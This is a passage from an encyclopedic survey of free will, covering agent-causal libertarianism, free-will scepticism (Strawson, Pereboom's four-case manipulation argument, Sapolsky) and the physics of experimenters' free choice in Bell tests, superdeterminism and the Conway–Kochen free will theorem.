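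Alfred Mele developed a more detailed two-stage model in 1995. He limits chance to beliefs whose coming to mind a person would not control even in a deterministic world. The person's judgement can still lead reliably to a decision, so they lose little or none of the control that a compatibilist would want them to have. They also gain what Mele calls *ultimate control*, because events and states outside them were not enough, at any earlier time, to bring about the decision. Laura Ekstrom once defended a related view that required indeterminism only when a person forms preferences, but she now places the indeterminism in the decision itself.

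Two-stage models are hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for being an incompatibilist. Most incompatibilists think that if an event is not up to me, and it is not up to me that this event leads to my action, then the action is not up to me. It was not up to the house buyer whether he remembered the floods, and once he had these thoughts, it was not up to him which decision they would produce. By this principle, his decision was not up to him. A libertarian could reject the principle, but would then need another reason to think that determinism rules out free will.

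### The agent as cause

In the theories discussed so far, a free choice has either no cause or only the kinds of cause that compatibilists accept. Chisholm (1964) argues in *Human Freedom and the Self* that neither is enough for responsibility. Suppose one man shoots another. If beliefs and desires that were not up to the gunman caused the shot, he was no more responsible for it than a badly built dam is for breaking in a flood. If nothing caused it, nobody was responsible. Chisholm concludes that the man himself, rather than any other event, must have caused at least one event in the action.

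Chisholm illustrates this with Aristotle's example of a man who uses a staff to move a stone. Events in the man's brain cause his muscles to move his hand, the hand's motion causes the staff's, and the staff's motion causes the stone's. Chisholm calls this causation of one event by another *transeunt*. But he thinks the man himself causes some event, probably in the brain, and he calls causation of an event by an agent *immanent*. The indeterminism lies here, since no earlier event makes the man cause that event.

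An obvious objection is that the man does nothing to his brain and may not even know he has one. Chisholm points out that when the man picks up the staff, he also disturbs the air and moves a shadow without knowing it, and he might make a brain event happen in the same way. A harder question is how an event the man causes differs from one that just happens. Chisholm answers that the only difference is that the man causes the first, and that he does nothing further to cause it. Chisholm adds that causation between events is no clearer, because nobody can say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened". The comparison is not quite fair, because experimenters can at least test whether A tends to follow when they bring about B, but they have no obvious way to test whether a person caused a particular event in his brain or nothing did.

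If Chisholm is right, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved" when we act, and our desires do not determine what we do. Timothy O'Connor prefers the phrase "not wholly moved movers" in *Agent causation* (1995). He holds that a decision consists in the agent's causing her own intention, and that a desire explains the decision if she intends to satisfy that desire. The woman with the glasses is a problem for him too, since her intention might not match the desire that moved her. O'Connor also argues that, by the nature of agency, nothing can determine an agent to cause what she causes. Murray objects in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* that O'Connor merely stipulates this and that his argument begs the question.

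On Randolph Clarke's account, the agent and her reasons cause the decision together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Leo, who is deciding whether to lie. His reasons for telling the truth have some chance of causing him to decide to tell it, and his reasons for lying have some chance of causing him to decide to lie. But a law of nature prevents either set of reasons from causing a decision unless Leo causes it too. Leo's reasons therefore explain his action in the ordinary way, but he is still an originator of his decision.

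Many philosophers find causation by an agent mysterious. They accept that water dissolves sugar, but think the real cause is a state of the water or an event involving it. But Pasnau (2024) quotes James Van Cleve's remark that in the eighteenth century, when Thomas Reid defended agent causation, people took it for granted and considered causation by events a dubious novelty. Steward (2011), in *Agency, Properties and Causation*, denies that we always understand a case better by replacing the substance with its properties. She accepts several kinds of causes, including substances and events, so she does not see agents as a strange exception in nature. But if every substance can be a basic cause, an electron may also be an undetermined source of what it does. A person would then have to differ from an electron by acting for a purpose.

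### Why the act happens when it does

The best-known objection to agent causation comes from a 1934 lecture by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad* discusses. Suppose a woman who has been sitting all evening decides at nine o'clock to stand up. If she is the whole cause of her decision, and nothing that happens in her is part of the cause, then nothing in the cause could make the decision occur at nine rather than at eight or ten, when she also exists. Broad thought that only events have dates, so the cause of a dated event must include another event. Because he also believed that free will requires agent causation, he concluded that free will is impossible.

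Clarke can answer easily because he counts events among the causes, and one of these may be the woman noticing the time just before nine. Chisholm cannot give this answer, or say that she caused the brain event by doing something at nine, since in his view she does nothing to cause it.

Chisholm could still reject Broad's demand to know what *determines* the date of the decision, because libertarians deny that anything does. A radioactive atom decays at a particular moment even if nothing fixed that moment in advance. McKay (2022), in *Is Agent Causation Possible?*, also thinks Broad's objection fails, because it assumes that there must be an explanation of why a free act occurred at one time and not another. But McKay argues that a slightly different objection succeeds, and that substances are never the fundamental causes of anything. The comparison with the atom is also a problem for agent-causal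 theorists, who want to show that a free act is more than a chance event.

### What the brain would have to be like

Every libertarian theory needs more than the falsity of determinism. Unless mental events are completely independent of physical ones, some events in the brain must be undetermined, and they must occur at the right stage of a decision.

Ginet needs more than the indeterminism that quantum mechanics may provide. An undetermined quantum event can still have causes that set its probability, whereas his free volitions have no causes. Everyday behaviour counts against that claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tony goes out to buy a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that, and if she had not asked, he would have stayed at home. Her request looks like a cause of what he did, and many ordinary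 actions are like this. If free actions must be uncaused, there may be very few of them. Some noncausal theorists avoid the problem by allowing a free action to have causes that do not determine it.

A two-stage model requires much less than Kane's theory, only some indeterminism in which memories and thoughts come to mind. Kane needs small undetermined events in neurons to grow until they affect whole networks, and he cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch's opinion that this cannot be ruled out. He also needs this amplification to happen when people are torn between options, and because of that conflict. Neuroscientists could in principle look for such a connection, so his theory is unusually testable. Kane insists that philosophy alone cannot show whether the brain works this way.

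On Chisholm's view, neuroscientists who traced a movement's causes back through the brain would have to reach an event that no earlier event had caused. This conflicts with causal closure unless the agent herself counts as a physical cause. Derk Pereboom argues that agent causation would have to be free of the laws of nature, and that the evidence is against such freedom. Clarke disagrees. In his theory, reasons could have the same chances of producing each decision as they do in an event-causal theory, so a brain scanner might never reveal whether the agent was also a cause. Physics could then leave room for agent causation without providing any evidence for it. *Quantum Action and Substance Causation* (Breidenbach and Sadasivan, 2025) discusses recent attempts to use quantum mechanics to defend an Aristotelian version of causation by substances, partly in answer to objections from causal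 closure.

Some libertarians, including O'Connor, appeal to the experience of deciding, in which it seems to us that we could go either way. Critics find it incredible that we could learn anything about the laws of physics from this feeling. Experience can be evidence about the laws, since someone who feels herself fall can infer that they allow falling. But her inference assumes that she really is falling, and the dispute is over whether our choices really are undetermined.

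Van Inwagen thinks we have a moral reason to believe in free will even without scientific evidence. He argues that people are sometimes responsible for what they do, and that they could not be if they lacked free will. An incompatibilist would conclude that determinism is false. But someone who doubts that the brain contains the right kind of indeterminism may reverse the argument and start to doubt that anyone is responsible for anything.

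## Free-will scepticism: no one deserves praise or blame in the basic sense

Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in the sense that matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* counts Spinoza, Schopenhauer, Nietzsche and the American lawyer Clarence Darrow among the sceptics. Sceptics can agree that a thief differs from a man who takes the wrong coat by mistake, but they deny that the thief has the control over his actions that *basic desert* requires.

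Caruso (2014) explains basic desert in a summary of Derk Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a leading defence of scepticism. A person deserves blame in the basic sense if she deserves it just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. A judge relies on basic desert if she fines a speeding driver because she thinks he ought to suffer for what he did, rather than to make the roads safer.

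### The regress argument

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, thinks that nobody could be responsible in this way, whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, explains what he means by "true" responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If people had it, it would at least make sense to say that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

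1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, including your values and desires.
2. To be truly responsible for what you do, you must therefore be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. You could only make this choice if you already had some values to choose by.
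5. You would have to be truly responsible for those values too, so you must have chosen them in the light of still earlier values.
6. You would need to have completed an infinite series of such choices, which is impossible. So you are not truly responsible for anything you do.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A lazy student may train herself to work hard, but her wish to change and her ability to keep trying came from the character she already had, and ultimately from her genes and early experience. Chance may have helped too, but she was not responsible for that either. Strawson makes the same objection to Kane, who thinks people partly form their own characters through undetermined efforts. If such an effort improves someone's character, Strawson asks why she isn't merely lucky. Adding a self that stands apart from her character and makes the decisions would not help,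 because that self's decisions would also result from the way it is.

Compatibilists reject step 2. They think a person can be responsible for an action if she was free from compulsion, whatever made her the way she is. Strawson replies that this is not the responsibility most people believe in. He imagines a man who is going to buy a cake with his last ten-pound note and passes a charity collector outside the shop. The man feels that what he does next is entirely up to him, and Strawson thinks he would still feel this if he accepted the argument.

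However, the example does not clearly support step 2, since the man need not think that he created his own character. Strawson himself says that many people think being fully aware of a choice is enough to be responsible for it. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation. The regress shows that nobody can be ultimately responsible for himself, but not that fair blame requires such responsibility.

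### Four murders

Pereboom's conclusion is less sweeping. He thinks that ordinary human beings lack free will, but not that every possible being must lack it (Campbell, Mickelson and White, *A Companion to Free Will*, 2023). He allows that the kind of agent Chisholm describes might have enough control, though he doubts that we are agents of that kind.

Pereboom's argument against compatibilism consists of four stories in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage. Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions in all of them. He is often selfish, so the murder is in character, but his desire to kill is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt's theory requires. He also responds to reasons, since he would have spared White if he had expected worse consequences for himself.

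In Case 1, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to alter Plum's brain just before he starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and they know that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise. In Case 2, the neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which leads him, as they intended, to decide to kill White years later. In Case 3, his community trains him to be selfish before he is old enough to resist. In Case 4, Plum grows up in normal circumstances in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature lead to the same selfish reasoning and the same decision.

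Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It should not matter whether the neuroscientists act a few seconds or forty years before the murder. It also does not matter that nobody manipulates Plum in Case 4, because he would still seem blameless if a machine that had formed by accident had affected his brain in the same way as the neuroscientists. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond his control determine his decision.

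This explanation is open to challenge. *The Manipulation Argument* (Mickelson 2017) discusses the alternative that Plum lacks responsibility because it is a matter of luck what kind of person he is. His character would be just as much a matter of luck in a world with chance, so the four cases would also count against libertarianism and lead back to Galen Strawson's conclusion.

A real murder case resembles Case 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Watson's 1987 essay on Robert Harris, who killed two boys with astonishing callousness. Harris's life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson thinks that learning about this history makes people ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he does not suggest that it had left Harris incapable of responsible action. A sceptic can point out that our judgements of someone depend partly on how he came to be the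 way he is, even when his capacities are intact. But people can be ambivalent about blaming Harris without believing that he deserves no blame.

### The zygote argument

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a person who will bring the event about. She assembles this zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. Mary's son, Ernie, becomes a rational adult with excellent self-control, and no one interferes with his brain. When the thirty years are up, he thinks carefully about what to do and does what Diana planned.

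The argument's first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him. The second is that his origin does not differ from that of anyone else in a deterministic universe in any way that matters to responsibility. It follows that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele presents the argument without committing himself to its conclusion.

A compatibilist can accept the comparison but start from the ordinary case. Suppose Mary had conceived an identical zygote in the usual way, and her son had lived an identical life. If he would be responsible for his actions, it is hard to see why a goddess's secret plan should excuse Ernie. People may therefore reach different conclusions depending on which son they consider first.

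### Replies on Plum's behalf and against him

Michael McKenna reasons in this reverse direction, starting from Case 4. He thinks it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, so if the cases do not differ in any way that matters, it is not clear in Case 1 either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt goes further and holds that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

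Pereboom answers that a person who is unsure about Case 4 should be willing to learn from other cases, and that Case 1 might resolve her doubt. This is a fair reply to McKenna, but it leaves open how much weight she should give her reaction to Case 1. McKenna's approach also has a serious drawback, because he has to allow that a man might deserve to suffer for a decision that other people produced in him by pressing a button moments earlier.

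Other compatibilists agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* argues that someone under direct manipulation does not exercise intentional agency. This objection was especially strong against Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, in which the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Pereboom later replaced this with a single intervention. Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) holds that the change was unnecessary and weakened the argument.

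Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, explains the difference by comparing Plum to a glass packed in styrofoam. The glass is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility by keeping it from breaking when someone drops it. Similarly, a paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight still has the ability to save lives but can't use it, and we don't blame him for failing to help unless he handcuffed himself. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists' button masks Plum's ability to decide based on reasons.

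An obvious difficulty is that Plum does seem to decide for reasons. Turyn compares him to a swimmer caught in a current that carries her along exactly the route she would have swum. Her movements look like an exercise of her ability, but the current mostly causes them. Turyn argues that determinism does not mask abilities in this way, because if it did, every fragile glass that happened to survive a fall in a deterministic world would have had its fragility masked.

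Pereboom points out that people often remain agents when something outside them briefly affects their behaviour. If a sports fan behaves badly out of disappointment when his team loses, we still hold him responsible. Turyn replies that the fan could have foreseen this and taken precautions, or that his disappointment only partly masks his abilities and so reduces his blame without removing it.

The main drawback of Turyn's reply is that he has to hold Plum responsible in Case 2, because nothing masks Plum's abilities when he decides to kill White, even though the neuroscientists programmed him to commit this murder. They could therefore produce a murderer who deserves blame by programming him early enough, but not by pressing a button at the last moment. Turyn accepts this because the intuition that Plum is innocent is much stronger in Case 1. But anyone who finds Plum equally innocent in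 Case 2 will need a different reply.

### Sapolsky's biological case

In *Determined: A Science of Life Without Free Will* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky tries to show in detail how biology and environment produce behaviour. A person's decision depends on her hormone levels that morning, past traumas, her parents' income, conditions in the womb and her genes. It may even depend on whether her ancestors were farmers or herders. She chose none of these things, and Sapolsky thinks that together they leave no room for free will.

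Sapolsky asks readers to picture a graduation ceremony where a man at the back is collecting the rubbish. He says that if this man and a graduate had swapped genes, time in the womb and childhoods, they would have swapped places. He also argues that as doctors discovered the causes of epilepsy and schizophrenia, people stopped blaming patients for their symptoms. He thinks we should stop blaming people for any of their behaviour, and that hating a person makes no more sense than hating a virus.

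Fischer, in a review of *Determined*, objects that Sapolsky rules out compatibilism by definition. Sapolsky asks for a neuron or brain that produces behaviour independently of its biological past as proof of free will. Compatibilists never claimed that there was one, and Fischer finds no argument against their theories in the book. He also calls Sapolsky's inference from epilepsy to all behaviour a hasty generalisation. Some causes excuse people because they disrupt practical reasoning, while others produce the normal capacity for it. A woman's genes and schooling may explain why she can weigh the consequences of a lie, but that does not mean she lacks this ability when she tells one.

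*Do We Have Free Will?* (Rome, 2025) contrasts *Determined* with *Free Agents*, also published in 2023, by Kevin Mitchell, another neuroscientist. Mitchell regards free will as an evolved biological function, and he thinks discoveries about the neural basis of rational control do not threaten moral responsibility. His disagreement with Sapolsky is partly about whether the brain is deterministic. Even if Sapolsky is right that it is, he still needs a philosophical argument to show that a person with normal capacities does not deserve blame. Pereboom offers such an argument, since Plum has those capacities in Case 4.

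### Life without basic desert

Sceptics still have to decide what to do. Pereboom argues that a person can deliberate rationally even if she believes determinism is true, as long as she is uncertain which option she will take and believes her deliberation will make a difference. Van Inwagen's example of a room with two doors shows why she needs the second belief. If she knows that one door is locked but not which one, she cannot rationally deliberate about which door to leave by, because she does not believe that choosing a door will get her through it.

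Sceptics can also still judge that cruelty is bad, although Pereboom concedes that judgements about duty may be harder to keep. He keeps a kind of blame. If a man breaks an important promise, his friend can ask him why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, and urge him to change. She does this to protect herself and others, to repair the friendship and to improve his character. Talking to him is worthwhile because he can respond to reasons, so the capacity that many compatibilists use to justify desert still matters.

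According to Pereboom, we must give up resentment and indignation, because they involve the belief that someone deserves them. P. F. Strawson feared that without such attitudes people would treat one another as objects to manage. Pereboom replies that a wrongdoer's friend can still feel hurt, disappointed or sad, and that she may get through to him better this way than by being angry. He adds that a sceptic may even feel fury when defending herself, an emotion we share "with bears and wolves". He is optimistic that life would be better on the whole, but admits that nobody has the evidence to settle this.

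The biggest change would be to criminal punishment. Retributivists think that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, and a sceptic has to reject this. Pereboom proposes treating dangerous criminals on the model of quarantine. People with a serious infectious disease usually did nothing to deserve confinement, but it can be right to confine them to protect others. The state may detain a violent offender for the same reason, even if he is not to blame in the basic sense. It must not make his life harder than safety requires, and it should try to rehabilitate him, just as doctors should try to cure the patients they isolate. For some minor offences, monitoring might be the most the state could justify.

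One objection is that this still uses the offender as a means to other people's safety. If he does not deserve to lose his freedom, it seems unfair to detain him for their protection. Pereboom answers that people have a right to defend themselves and others, but only by the least harmful means that will work. This limit is stricter than in theories that justify punishment by deterrence, which might permit very harsh sentences, or even the punishment of an innocent person, if that prevented enough crime. Caruso presents the limit as an advantage of the model. It does not remove the unfairness altogether, because even a harmless detention takes away the offender's freedom, but the same is true of quarantine, which most people accept.

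Caruso has since become one of the best-known defenders of scepticism. He argues in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026) that people would live better if they gave up the belief in free will, which he thinks encourages moral anger and helps to justify harsh punishment and economic inequality. He calls his position "optimistic skepticism". The book covers love, friendship and creativity as well as criminal justice. It also develops an account of virtue in which sceptics may find it easier to acquire qualities such as empathy and humility.

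The physicist Sean Carroll (2026) interviewed Caruso for episode 369 of his podcast *Mindscape* and found that they disagreed less than he had expected. Caruso accepts that people make choices and that the state should enforce its laws. Carroll had the impression that Caruso rejects free will because of the consequences of believing in it, above all the idea that people deserve punishment. But a harmful belief can still be true, so the case for scepticism still depends on arguments like Pereboom's.

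## The requirement that an observer be free to choose what to observe

Even an experimenter who denies free will has to treat her choice of what to measure as free. If she measures some particles in one way and some in another, her results mean little unless her choices were independent of the state the particles were already in. Some authors go further and hold that a theory of consciousness must leave the observer in control of what she observes, or at least independent of it. Physicists in the tradition of Niels Bohr base this on what experiments require. John Sanfey, an independent researcher, bases it on experience itself, and the physicist Max Tegmark bases it on the physical properties that conscious matter must have.

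### Bohr's experimenter and Bell's theorem

An experimenter can set up equipment to measure an electron's position precisely or its momentum precisely, but not both at once. Bohr thought that statements about the electron make sense only in relation to the equipment she chooses. Quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of the results once she has chosen, but it does not predict her choice. Bohr treated the freedom to choose as part of doing experiments and offered no theory of how the mind exercises it. Henry Stapp later built such a theory on Bohr's idea and John von Neumann's mathematics.

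More recent theories also take this freedom for granted. In *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) describe physical interaction as an exchange of answers to yes-or-no questions, so any quantum system can count as an observer. Observers become agents once the theory includes the "standard freedom of choice assumption", which the paper does not derive.

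John Bell's theorem shows exactly what physicists need to assume. A source sends a pair of entangled photons to two distant stations, where Alice and Bob each choose between two detector settings. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden properties of the photons, which physicists write as *λ*, fix the results for every setting, and that no influence travels faster than light. If *x* is Alice's setting and *y* is Bob's, measurement independence is the assumption that

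*P*(*x*, *y* | *λ*) = *P*(*x*, *y*), or equivalently *P*(*λ* | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*λ*).

Knowing the hidden properties would not help anyone guess the settings, or vice versa.

The usual test combines four correlations, one for each pair of settings. Each correlation *E* is +1 if Alice and Bob always get the same result and −1 if they never do. The CHSH inequality, named after the initials of the four physicists who published it in 1969, states that

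*S* = |*E*₁₁ + *E*₁₂ + *E*₂₁ − *E*₂₂| ≤ 2.

To see why, let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the results that a pair of photons would give for Alice's two settings, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the results for Bob's. For each pair, the sum in the inequality becomes *A*₁(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *A*₂(*B*₁ − *B*₂). If Bob's two results are the same, the second bracket is zero, and if they differ, the first is zero. Either way the sum is +2 or −2, so its average must lie between −2 and +2. Quantum mechanics predicts values of up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

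But Alice and Bob can measure each pair with only one combination of settings, so they have to estimate the four correlations from different pairs. They must assume that the pairs measured with one combination were like the pairs measured with the others. If the photons the source sent depended on the settings to be used, they could always agree for the first three combinations and always disagree for the fourth, and *S* would be 4. *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) argues that the freedom of the settings ultimately means only that the samples must be representative.

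Bell wrote that the settings must be "in some sense free variables", perhaps "at the whim of experimenters". In mathematics, a free variable is a quantity that the theory takes as given and does not calculate. A value of *S* above 2 shows that either measurement independence or the ban on faster-than-light influence is false. It therefore does not refute determinism, and the de Broglie–Bohm theory is deterministic but allows faster-than-light influence.

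### People, random numbers and quasars

Physicists have repeatedly measured values above 2, usually using electronic devices to choose the settings. These devices are physical, so hidden properties might influence them too. Bell suggested using people, but a person can produce only about three random bits per second, and a strong test may need millions.

Abellán, Acín and colleagues solved this problem with an online game, described in *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018). About 100,000 people typed 97,347,490 zeros and ones. An algorithm tried to predict each digit, and players scored better if they were hard to predict. The organisers sent the digits to 12 laboratories on five continents, which ran 13 experiments with photons, atoms and superconducting circuits. The main event of this BIG Bell Test took place on 30 November 2016. The players' digits were not very random.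 They typed 0 about 52 percent of the time, and switched between 0 and 1 about 64 percent of the time. The test is still valid, because the choices only have to be independent of the hidden properties.

Most of the experiments clearly violated their inequalities. One weakness was that light can cross the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, so information about a person's choice could have reached the distant detector before the measurement there. The organisers relied partly on the variety of the experiments, since one hidden influence would have had to produce the right results in very different equipment. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) describes one of the experiments in detail and calculates how much hidden variables would have to constrain people's choices to reproduce its results.

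Abellán and colleagues think that human free choice closes the loophole left by physical devices. They conclude that if human will is free and nothing travels faster than light, then some physical events are impossible to predict. A determinist need not accept that human will is free, since she thinks the players' brains are physical devices too.

Another approach is to base the settings on events in the remote past. In *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment on La Palma in the Canary Islands. Two large telescopes, each about 500 metres from the source of the entangled photons, collected light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. The equipment switched to one setting if a quasar photon was redder than a certain wavelength and to the other if it was bluer. Alice's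 light had left its quasar 7.78 billion years earlier, and Bob's 12.21 billion. In 17 minutes, the team measured an *S* of 2.65, 9.3 standard deviations beyond what a local theory allows. A second run of 12 minutes, with a nearer quasar for Alice, gave 2.63.

If a local mechanism linked the settings to the photons, it must have acted at least 7.78 billion years ago. This rules out 96 percent of the region of space and time from which anything could have influenced the experiment. An earlier test with starlight from the Milky Way went back only about 600 years. Rauch and colleagues have to assume that nothing selectively changed the colour of the quasar light on its way, and that the photons they detected were a fair sample. *Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons* (2013), which proposed such experiments, points out that a hidden mechanism would need information about the quasar light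 to survive across cosmic distances, and that the source would have to pick out this information from everything else in its past.

| What chose the settings | Where | *S* (local limit 2, quantum limit 2.83) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Vienna | 2.639 |
| Quantum random numbers | Vienna | 2.643 |
| People | Munich | 2.427 |
| Quantum random numbers | Munich | 2.413 |
| Quasars, first pair | La Palma | 2.65 |
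| Quasars, second pair | La Palma | 2.63 |

Bell tests in Vienna and Munich gave almost the same results whether random number generators or people chose the measurement settings. A random number generator has no will, so Bell's theorem requires something weaker than free will. Even a deterministic computer program could choose the settings, as long as its output is unrelated to the particles.

*What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?* (2020) distinguishes several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that scientists need free will to do science. Another is that if people have free will, their choices satisfy measurement independence in at least some experiments. Bell did not make the further claim that measurement independence fails if nobody has free will, and the random number generator shows that claim is mistaken.

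### Superdeterminism

Physicists can still reject measurement independence altogether. In a superdeterministic theory, the settings and the hidden properties are correlated no matter how the experimenter chooses the settings. The best-known defenders of this idea are the physicists Gerard 't Hooft, Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer. The idea is attractive because it would keep both determinism and the ban on faster-than-light influence. Hossenfelder argues in *Superdeterminism* (2020) that no other known approach can do this and also account for the observed correlations.

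The correlation has to hold however the settings are chosen. *On Superdeterministic Rejections of Settings Independence* (2020) considers an experimenter who takes her settings from the digits of π. Nothing in the past caused those digits to be what they are, so it is hard to see how a common cause could link them to the photons. A superdeterminist can say that the past led the experimenter to start at a particular digit at a particular moment and also prepared suitable photons. The superdeterminist would then need a similar explanation for the players of the online game and for the quasars. Bell admitted that he could not exclude such influences, but in a 1981 remark quoted in *Comment on "A Loophole of All 'Loophole-Free' Bell-Type Theorems"* (2020), he called the idea "even more mind boggling" than causes that travel faster than light.

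The most serious objection is that superdeterminism would undermine all experiments. Doctors test a drug by choosing at random which patients receive it. If random choices can be correlated with whatever the experimenter is trying to measure, the patients who received the drug may be the ones who were going to recover anyway, and the trial would not show whether the drug works. Hossenfelder denies that superdeterminism threatens science or that it always needs finely adjusted initial conditions. Defenders reply that measurement independence could fail for quantum particles and still hold for patients, just as other quantum effects disappear in large objects. This reply is reasonable in principle, but it needs a detailed theory that predicts where independence fails, because otherwise physicists are making an exception only for the experiments that cause trouble.

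In *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019), Hossenfelder and Palmer call free will a "red herring" in this debate. They distinguish the ability to have done otherwise from the ability to do what one wishes, and argue that superdeterminism conflicts only with the first. On an incompatibilist view they are right, since ordinary determinism already raises the same problem.

The compatibilist's answer may depend on the details of the theory. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) illustrates some of the options with imaginary goblins. If the goblins find out which setting Alice will choose and send particles to suit it, she could have chosen another setting, and they would have sent other particles. But if the particles come first and make only one setting possible, she was not free to choose the other setting for those particles, although she is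 free to do many other things. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) draws a similar line between superdeterminism, in which the hidden properties constrain the settings, and models in which the settings affect the hidden properties backwards in time.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen tried to derive a conclusion about particles from the freedom of experimenters. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) consider particles of a type called spin 1. An experimenter can measure the square of such a particle's spin in any direction, and the result is always 0 or 1. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

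- **SPIN:** Measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- **TWIN:** Physicists can prepare pairs of particles that give the same result whenever Alice and Bob measure them in the same direction.
- **MIN:** If Alice and Bob are so far apart that no light signal could pass between their measurements, each can choose freely, and neither choice affects the response of the other's particle. Bob chooses one of 33 directions, and Alice one of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions.

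SPIN and TWIN are predictions of quantum mechanics, while MIN comes from relativity and the assumption of free choice. According to relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about whether Alice or Bob measured first. An observer for whom Bob chose later will deny that his choice could have affected Alice's particle.

Conway and Kochen then suppose that earlier events determine both responses. MIN allows the response of Bob's particle to depend on his direction but not on Alice's choice, so the particle has a fixed answer, 0 or 1, for each of his 33 directions. TWIN requires Alice's particle to give the same answers, and SPIN then requires every set of three perpendicular directions to have exactly one 0. But Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in the 1960s that no such assignment exists for some sets of directions, and none exists for these 33. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) states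 the core of the proof without mentioning freedom: nobody can assign definite results to all possible experiments on the twins without violating SPIN or TWIN.

Conway and Kochen conclude that if people have free will, then elementary particles have "their own small share" of it. They suggest that the freedom of particles is the ultimate explanation of ours, and they dismiss compatibilism as unnecessary now that determinism has lost its support. But they use "free" to mean only that a response is not a function of earlier events. *The Free Will Theorem*, their first version, states that the particles have exactly the property that it assumes the experimenters have.

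Austin's nervous twitch would have that property too if it happened by chance. In *Quantum randomness and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2010) say that the particles have freedom but no control, whereas a person who chooses a setting has both. They speculate that observers need the human kind of free will even to be aware of a theory such as quantum mechanics, but nothing in the theorem supports this. Conway and Kochen admit that a computer program could replace Alice and Bob, but add that someone would still have to choose the program freely, since a stubborn determinist could say that this choice was fixed from the beginning of time. However, a fixed choice can still be independent of the particles. In *On the Free Will Theorem*, Kochen (2022) later gave a version of the theorem that does not use the experimenter's free will.

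*What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues, 2009) argues that the theorem proves much less than Conway and Kochen say. They claim it rules out both deterministic theories and theories in which the particles respond by chance. The result for deterministic theories is not new, because Bell showed in 1964 that deterministic theories satisfying a condition like MIN conflict with quantum mechanics. Goldstein and colleagues show that the claim about theories with chance is false.

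In one of their counterexamples, each of Alice's three possible results has a probability of one third, and Bob gets 0 a third of the time, whatever Alice and Bob choose. The joint probabilities ensure that the results agree whenever the directions match. SPIN and TWIN hold, and neither person's choice changes the probabilities at the other end, which is the natural meaning of MIN when chance is involved.

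Conway and Kochen had argued that chance makes no difference, because one could draw all the random numbers in advance and treat them as part of the past. One could prepare a random list for each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices. Goldstein and colleagues reply that each particle's response would then depend on which list applies, and so on both people's choices, which MIN forbids. Kochen suggested to one of the group that MIN should require the actual result, not just its probability, to be independent of the distant choice. The group could not see what this would mean in a theory with chance. Their criticism seems decisive against the claim about chance. The remaining result applies only to deterministic theories, and not to those that reject MIN, such as the de Broglie–Bohm theory.

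### Sanfey's argument from experience

In *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, Sanfey (2023) argues that a conscious observer always has a choice, even without any equipment, and that this choice always has consequences. He wants to start only from what anyone can know for certain while conscious. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is happening now, and I am not consciously causing it. I could not do so without being aware of it.
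2. In any experience, the observer and the observed are present at the same time. Physical causes come before their effects, so neither is physically causing the other at that moment.
3. It is therefore logically possible that I am made of a different substance from what I observe. Perhaps a physical world exists independently of me, or perhaps my unconscious mind produces everything I perceive. My experience cannot settle which is true, so I have a choice between realism and idealism.
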